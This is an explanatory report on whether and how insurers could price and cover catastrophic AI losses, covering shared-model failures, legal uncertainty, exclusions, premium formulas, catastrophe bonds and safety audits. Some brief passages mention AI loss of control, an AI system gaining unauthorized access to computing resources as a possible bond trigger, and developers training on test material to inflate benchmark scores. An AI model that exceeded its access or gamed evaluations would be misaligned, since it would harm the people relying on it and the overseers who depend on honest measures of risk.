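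A backup can also fail for the same reason as the main system. When a data center owned by the French cloud company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers lost their backups too because these were stored in the same building. Similarly, a customer's main and backup AI providers could depend on the same cloud company. Insurers would need to trace these dependencies through several layers of suppliers, and Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks them systematically.

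Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public descriptions of what insurers cover. They concluded that reliance on a few underlying models was the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. One fault could bring claims to many insurers at once, and the losses could then fall on the same reinsurers. Cyber insurers already face this problem with cloud providers, so it is less new than Leung and colleagues suggest. AI makes it harder because a fault in a model can cause losses without interrupting service.

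Insurers may also be exposed to shared AI failures through their own use of AI. According to *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), if several risk-modeling vendors build on one AI model, buying estimates from all of them would not protect an insurer against that model's errors. The paper adds that the same error can have different financial consequences for insurers with different customers and data.

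### Victims who are not customers

Dependence data covers harm to the businesses that use an AI model, but little of the harm that the model or its users cause to others. If criminals use a model to write malware, their victims may never have bought anything from its developer. An insurer could know exactly which of its customers use each model and still not know which of them the malware would reach.

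Listing the possible events would not solve this problem. Moody's points out that moving a hurricane's landfall by a hundred yards hardly changes an insurer's loss, so a manageable set of simulated storms can represent the rest. A cyber model that listed every scenario would need billions, because each piece of software adds its own risks. Small differences also matter more for cyber losses, since malware that works on one version of a program may fail on the next.

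Modelers can group attacks by the software they exploit, as cyber vendors do. To model AI agents that deal with agents at other companies, they would also need to know which agents interact. Trout and colleagues warn that such agents could set off feedback loops, as trading programs have done in flash crashes. They expect that no more than fifty people in the world study these failures full-time.

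### Losses that depend on the courts

Much of the loss from AI may be liability, which terrorism models generally leave out. After a bombing, an adjuster can value the damage before any court rules on who was to blame. But the same injury could cost an AI developer's insurer nothing or tens of millions of dollars, depending on what courts decide the developer owed the victim.

Courts have little precedent to go on. In an early case, Air Canada had to honor a refund policy its chatbot invented. A Minnesota solar company has since sued Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions. They count about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% in a year.

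Legal uncertainty also makes separate claims rise and fall together. Suppose 1,000 people each claim $2 million from companies that one insurer covers, and each claim has a 20% chance of success:

| | Courts decide each claim separately | One ruling decides every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $400 million | $400 million |
| Standard deviation | $25 million | $800 million |
| Chance of paying the full $2 billion | Practically zero | 20% |

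The 1,000 injuries could have happened in different years and involved different AI models, so the insurer would find no provider common to them. Trout and colleagues write that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

They hope that technical standards will reduce the uncertainty by giving courts a common idea of reasonable care. A legislature could go further and let a company defend itself by showing that it met a recognized standard. But in most US negligence cases, certification alone would rarely decide the outcome, because courts weigh the cost of further precautions against the harm they would have prevented. A modeler can assign a probability to each possible ruling, but has to rely on lawyers' judgment to do so, whereas a terrorism model uses blast physics.

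### Chains of consequences

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of economic output over five years. Businesses might stop using AI, investors might sell their shares in AI companies, and insurers might withdraw cover, as they did after September 11.

Their own figures for September 11 suggest a much smaller multiplier. They put the total loss at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost output, and the direct loss of life and property at $56 billion, so the total was less than three times the direct loss. Turning $100 billion into several trillion requires a multiplier of 20 or more. This could happen if the economy depends on AI far more than it depended on office towers or air travel in 2001, but no tested model links the steps between the two figures.

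Private insurers would not pay for most of the losses in a recession, but they would pay for some, such as income that a policyholder loses because its supplier's AI system has failed. Each additional step between the initial failure and the insured loss makes the estimate less certain, as with the cloud failure in the Treasury's 2026 scenario.

### How much private insurers could bear

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues divide AI catastrophes by size. They expect losses up to the "low tens of billions" of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. They call larger risks, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or loss of control, societal-scale risks, and say governments would have to provide most of the cover for them. Elsewhere they draw the line at $50 billion, as a rule of thumb.

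Losses from the same type of event can fall on either side of the line. Lloyd's estimated in 2017 that an extreme cloud failure would cost between $15 billion and $121 billion worldwide, according to Actuarial Review. Which side a loss falls on also depends on whether total or insured losses are counted. Trout and colleagues put US losses from the CrowdStrike outage in the tens of billions, but insurers' share was probably no more than $1.5 billion.

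After September 11, insurers paid more than $50 billion in current dollars, with no federal program to reimburse them. Insurance Journal's *Actuaries to White House* (2006) reports that actuaries put the insured loss from a large nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack on New York at $778 billion and could find no private source of money for it. Munich Re put insured losses in 2025, mostly from wildfires and storms, at $108 billion. These figures suggest that $50 billion is a cautious estimate of what the whole industry could pay once, and that it could not pay several hundred billion.

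But most of that capital backs other risks, and insurers would have to be willing to expose it to AI losses. Cyber insurers worldwide collected about $15 billion in premiums in 2024, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), so a $50 billion loss would exceed three years of premiums.

Capital for cyber risk is plentiful. The American Academy of Actuaries reported in May 2026 that reinsurers were offering more cyber cover than insurers wanted to buy, and that rates for one common type of cover had fallen 32% at the January renewals. Investors had also bought catastrophe bonds covering cyber events, including one for cloud outages. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that private reinsurance still cannot overcome the limits of the cyber market and wants a separate federal program. The two sources can both be right, because falling prices show that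 reinsurers want more business of the kind and size they already have, not that they would cover a $50 billion loss.

An AI catastrophe could also reduce insurers' capital just as claims arrived. Insurers invest largely in bonds and shares, and Trout and colleagues say the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. A disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could sharply lower the value of insurers' investments, whereas a hurricane in Florida has little effect on them.

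Insurers may refuse to cover losses well below the most they could pay, as they did with NBCR terrorism. Property insurers' exclusions applied even to the contamination of a single building, because insurers could not be sure that the next attack would be that small. AI insurers could exclude faults in widely used models for the same reason, even though most such faults would cause only small losses.

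Nuclear power is another reason not to treat the $50 billion line as a forecast of what insurers will sell. Trout and colleagues describe a US system in which ordinary insurers cover only about the first $500 million of liability for an accident, reactor operators together cover roughly the next $13 billion, and the government backs them. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would insure one another through a mutual company. But there are far fewer frontier AI developers than reactors. If five developers shared a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion, and the others would owe more if the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt.

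## Whether insurers would set AI premiums by such a model

At the end of 2026, insurers do not charge separately for most of their cover against AI losses. General liability, professional liability and cyber policies cover many of these losses because they do not mention AI, much as commercial policies covered terrorism before 2001. Insurers call this silent cover, and Trout and colleagues report that in March it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. A catastrophe model can influence a premium only if the insurer charges for the risk, so its usefulness for setting premiums depends on what replaces silent cover.

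### Which insurers exclude AI and which cover it

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose terrorism exclusion most states approved in 2002, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them. The broadest removes coverage for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from a general liability policy. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third applies to harm from a company's products and completed work.

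Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach. ISO defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. If an engineer used a chatbot while designing a ladder that later collapsed, the manufacturer's insurer might argue that the injury arose out of AI. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, as saying that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty."

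More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the think tank CSIS. It cites an April news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Insurers with approval don't have to exclude AI, and in September most insurers' policies still did not mention it, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Terrorism insurers were in a similar position in early 2002, when they had permission to exclude terrorism but many policies had not yet come up for renewal. However, they had just paid for an enormous loss, and AI insurers are seeking exclusions before any such loss has occurred.

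Other insurers sell explicit AI cover, and Leung and colleagues found that they emphasize different kinds of failure. In November Cowbell announced a policy for smaller US businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

| Seller | Main emphasis of its AI cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | AI models that perform worse than promised, including those that deteriorate over time |
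| Armilla and parts of Lloyd's | False outputs and broader AI liability |
| CFC and Tokio Marine Kiln | Intellectual property and technology errors |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Cowbell | AI agents that act on a business's behalf |

The market was still changing in September, when CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy after a similar move by Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

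Leung and colleagues checked 55 AI threats against 14 AI insurance products, six older kinds of insurance and six sets of exclusions, using evidence available in May. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people judged whether the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, left it unclear or took no public position. They relied on insurers' public statements rather than contract wording. If a product page mentioned false outputs, they counted these as covered, even though the policy might contain conditions that defeated most claims. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound. The study describes what insurers want to sell and gives no evidence of whether they have priced it well.

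Insurers offer only small amounts of AI cover. CSIS puts the highest limits from specialist AI insurers at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

### How insurers price AI policies

Little public information exists about the prices of these policies, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives some benchmarks. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit a year, and cover for technology companies' professional errors costs 0.3% to 3%. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a frontier AI developer would have to pay 6% to 10% for catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. He expects that insurers would probably not offer cover well above $500 million. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence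 Underwriting Company, which specializes in AI insurance.

A premium of 10% of the policy limit would cover expected claims, before expenses, even if the insurer paid the full limit once every ten years on average. Insurers who quote such prices may expect losses less often, but they have no estimate they trust, so much of the premium is probably a loading for uncertainty.

For businesses that use AI agents, Trout and colleagues propose a formula:

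premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per task, and exposure is the number of tasks. The next three terms adjust the result for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and the chance that one fault causes losses for many customers.

Suppose an agent handles 200,000 tasks a year, one task in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim is $500,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If good safeguards multiply this by 0.8, a risky industry by 1.5 and accumulation by 1.25, the result is $150,000. If profit is 25% of the premium, the premium is $200,000.

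A catastrophe model would supply the accumulation factor, but the formula makes the charge for shared failures proportional to the customer's ordinary error rate. A customer that halves its error rate also halves that charge, even though it still depends on the same underlying AI model. Insurers could avoid this by calculating the charges for ordinary errors and shared failures separately and adding them.

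### Whether a model would bring insurers in

Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 large companies could buy AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars, but only if insurers cooperate on incident data, catastrophe models, technical standards and policy wording. That condition makes the forecast closer to a plan than a prediction. Such limits would be at least 20 times the highest specialist limit now, although a company can combine policies from several insurers. Several of the authors work for companies that could profit from such a market.

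The current exclusions are weaker evidence against the forecast than they seem, because insurers cannot easily sell AI cover while their ordinary policies include it for free. Insurers likewise excluded hacking from standard policies and sold separate cyber cover, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects customers to buy back AI cover in the same way. But CSIS says the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and Trout notes that most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some catastrophes.

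Customers also have to want the cover. In a Geneva Association survey cited by Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI, and over two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more for it. But Snape (2026) reports in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* that Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance broker CRC Specialty, said customers may not buy the cover until there are real losses. Kessler's view deserves more weight because a broker sees how customers spend their budgets, while survey respondents don't have to buy anything.

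Nuclear insurance raises a harder problem for the forecast, because even insurers that are satisfied with their prices may not want to risk more capital on a single accident. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of companies that covers US reactor operators' liability, has been profitable, but Trout reports that its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957.

A catastrophe model would remove only some of the obstacles to insuring AI. CSIS cites an assessment against nine standard criteria of insurability, in which generative AI clearly failed three: the frequency of losses, the maximum possible loss, and how much the insurer knows compared with its customer. A trusted model could estimate the frequency and the maximum loss, but it could not reduce that maximum or provide information that a customer had withheld from the insurer.

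Trout and colleagues themselves advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying AI models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply. A catastrophe model would be most useful for pricing these losses, which could affect many policyholders at once. The market could therefore grow for several years by covering smaller, separate losses, even if insurers don't trust any catastrophe model.

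If insurers did come to trust such a model, regulators might be less of an obstacle than New York's were in 2003. Trout expects the first AI cover to come mainly from surplus lines insurers, which generally don't need approval for their rates.

### What bond investors would charge

Catastrophe bonds show how a modeled expected loss becomes a price. Investors put money into a fund that holds it in safe assets, and the company seeking protection pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays the company, and the investors lose some or all of their money.

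Investors need to know what share of the fund they should expect to lose each year. Suppose one kind of disaster has a 1% annual chance and would use up the whole fund, while another has a 2% chance and would use up half. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100% + 0.02 × 50% = 2% a year. This is the average annual loss from a catastrophe model, as a percentage of the fund.

In January 2026 Reti and Weil proposed that frontier AI developers issue such bonds, in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). They calculate the coupon as

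coupon = expected loss + (expected loss × risk multiple).

The multiple is the investors' reward for taking the risk, and it has historically been about 2 to 5, with higher values for new or poorly modeled risks. For AI, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. If five developers paid $10 million each, their $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

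The coupon depends heavily on the 2% expected loss, which does not come from an event catalogue. With the same multiples, an expected loss of 0.5% would give a coupon of 2.5% to 3.5%, and one of 8% would give 40% to 56%. Developers would probably find the first coupon cheap and the second absurd. Estimates of AI risk can easily differ by more than this factor of 16. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, the upper end of the range was about 85 times the lower end.

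The example also shows how much a credible model could save developers. At least 80% of the proposed coupon is a loading above the expected loss. If investors trusted the estimate enough to accept a multiple of 2, the coupon would fall to 6%, and a $400 million fund would cost developers $24 million a year instead of $40 million to $56 million. Developers could save this much even if the model's estimate of the risk were no lower than investors had assumed.

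Part of the loading would remain even with a perfect model. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster could cause AI companies' shares to fall just as bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but they would presumably want a higher coupon to cover the cost.

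Modelers would also have to estimate the chance of a payout, which depends on how the bond defines a disaster. If it pays only after a court awards damages, they must predict court rulings. If it pays when industry-wide AI losses exceed a set amount, they must model every developer. The bond could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to computing resources above some threshold. Modelers could study that more directly, but the payout might not match the harm. For example, a loosely written bond could have paid out after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face even if the financial damage was small.

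Reti and Weil argue that even a failed bond sale would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they could not estimate the risk, disliked its link to the stock market or did not understand when the bond would pay. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds can reveal the price of AI risk, because developers know far more than investors and someone still has to do the costly work of estimating the losses. They also note that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

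A first bond could still be a useful experiment, because someone would have to publish a definition of an AI catastrophe and an expected loss that investors could dispute. It would provide little protection, since a $500 million fund could pay only a third of Anthropic's settlement, or 1% of the losses from a $50 billion disaster.

### What an underwriter could learn about a developer

Reti and Weil propose that safer developers pay a lower coupon, based on an independent index of their safety practices. Insurers would need similar information to charge developers different premiums. Terrorism insurers rarely had such information, so the security setting in RMS's model went largely unused. An AI insurer could examine each frontier developer closely because there are only a few.

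Test results are the most obvious evidence. Trout and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails in normal use, which can help estimate the probability of a loss. In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail as badly as possible, which can help estimate how severe a loss would be.

Neither works well for the rare failures that matter most to a catastrophe insurer. In the earlier pricing example, one task in a million led to a claim. The insurer would need about three million error-free test tasks to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than one in a million.

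Many published test scores are even less useful. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarizes a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Leading models score about 95% on a well-known science test and about 98% on a programming test, so the scores hardly distinguish one customer's risk from another's. Some developers train their models on material from the tests, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. The tests also don't measure whether several customers' systems would fail at the same time.

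Gallagher Re was also concerned about access, because Anthropic had limited Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners. The broker warned that if developers often restrict their most capable models and keep independent evaluators out, insurers will be pricing uncertainty instead of risk, which usually leads to higher premiums or narrower cover.

How much this matters depends on whom the insurer covers. An insurer of ordinary businesses mainly wants to know what attackers can do, and it can learn some of that from similar models that are already public. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, performed comparably to Mythos on the same cyberattack tests. An insurer of Anthropic itself would need to know about Mythos and Anthropic's safeguards, but it could make access to the model a condition of cover, even though the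 model is closed to the public. Where secrecy is unavoidable, Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests.

Audits can check things that tests of a model miss, such as who can override a safety decision and how quickly staff can shut a system down. They are also more reliable than questionnaires, which customers sometimes answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. But an annual audit soon goes out of date. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating technical tests about every three months.

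Incident reports show what has gone wrong, but using them to set premiums could make them less reliable, because a developer whose premium rises with every incident it reports has a reason to investigate and report less. Trout and colleagues want disclosure to be mandatory, particularly for near misses, partly because of evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

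Other insurers have charged safer customers less. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers' premiums have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineering inspections, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. Pool Re's largest terrorism discount was 10%. Trout reports that the nuclear inspection ratings agree with assessments by the US nuclear regulator and an industry safety body. This suggests that inspectors notice the same problems, but accidents are too rare to show whether the premiums differ by the right amount.

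### When insurers model causes instead of waiting for claims

Insurers entering a new market usually start with low limits and see what claims arrive. Trout argues that this is cheaper than modeling the causes of loss, and that competition encourages it because an insurer that underprices its first policies gains customers and claims data. The approach does not work for catastrophes, since the first claim could ruin the insurer. Insurers facing such risks usually leave the market, and again have little reason to build a model.

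He expects insurers to invest in modeling causes when past claims are a poor guide and the possible losses are large enough to justify the expense. They must also be exposed to those losses, which may require a law that stops them from excluding the risk. The incentive is stronger if the risk is concentrated in a few large policies, because one investigation protects a lot of money. Insurance insiders told him that policies with limits above about $100 million receive far more attention than others. The incentive is also stronger if a single specialist insurer covers the industry, since no competitor can wait for it to make a customer safer and then offer that customer a lower price.

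Trout draws on four historical cases:

- **Nuclear power.** Insurers began covering reactors after Congress passed a law in 1957 that required insurance and provided a government backstop. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.
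- **Cyberattacks.** US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, despite two major attacks that year. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic.
- **Pandemics.** Life insurers had modeled pandemics and coped well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses.
- **Terrorism.** Insurers had not priced a catastrophic attack before September 11. Afterwards, the premium that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

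Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price risks fairly well once they recognize them, even with little data, but fail badly when they haven't considered a risk at all.

The nuclear case is his best evidence, but calculating an accident rate from a premium requires first removing the loading, the amount charged above the expected loss. If insurers had expected one accident in 2,000 years and charged five times the expected loss, their premiums alone would have implied one in 400 years. The insurers may therefore have been more cautious than the government without knowing more about the risk.

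The cyber figures show only that premiums were high enough for the losses that occurred, so they can't establish whether insurers had priced a much larger catastrophe correctly. They also leave out cyber losses that companies claimed under property policies. Terrorism fits the theory less well than Trout suggests, because insurers still charged nothing for it after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, even though they recognized the danger.

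Trout does not expect the conditions for modeling to arise in frontier AI without government action. He would require a few leading developers to buy about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, and would not let any of them use an insurer it owns alone. He hopes this would lead them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could borrow engineers from its members. If the annual premium were 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, each developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover.

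### The pricing objection

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell which AI developers are safer. Trout accepts this would be difficult, but points out that a government regulator would have the same problem. He also argues that insurers can influence safety without setting precise prices. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies that do not require a second proof of identity at login, and AI insurers could insist on particular safeguards too.

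In his view, even crude premiums could discourage developers from expanding too quickly. An insurer can easily observe how large a developer's operations are and which industries use its products. Charging more for larger or riskier operations would make developers pay something now for possible future disasters. It would not reward them for operating more carefully at the same scale.

Experience with terrorism insurance supports the skeptics. Insurers had to offer the cover and had catastrophe models, but they used the models mainly to limit their accumulated exposure and often priced the cover as a flat percentage of the policy's whole premium. If AI insurers did the same, two developers of equal size would pay equal premiums even if one spent an extra $100 million on safety. Minimum requirements would help only if insurers knew which safeguards prevent catastrophes, and they have no catastrophic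 AI losses to learn from. A liability insurer may also find it cheaper to help a developer win lawsuits than to help it prevent harm, as Trout acknowledges.

Trout's mandate would give insurers a stronger incentive to investigate than the terrorism program did. Terrorism insurers collected a few thousand dollars from a typical large building and had free federal reinsurance for the largest losses. An AI insurer would collect more than $100 million from each developer and could lose $2 billion. If its prices varied as much as those of nuclear insurers, the gap between a safe developer and a risky one could be $48 million a year on a base premium of $120 million. That would pay for a permanent team of inspectors and be large enough for a developer to notice.

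The comparison with nuclear power is weaker on timing. A reactor changes slowly, so an inspection in March is still useful in December. An AI developer may have released a new model by then, so its insurer would have to inspect and reprice more than once a year to reward safety.
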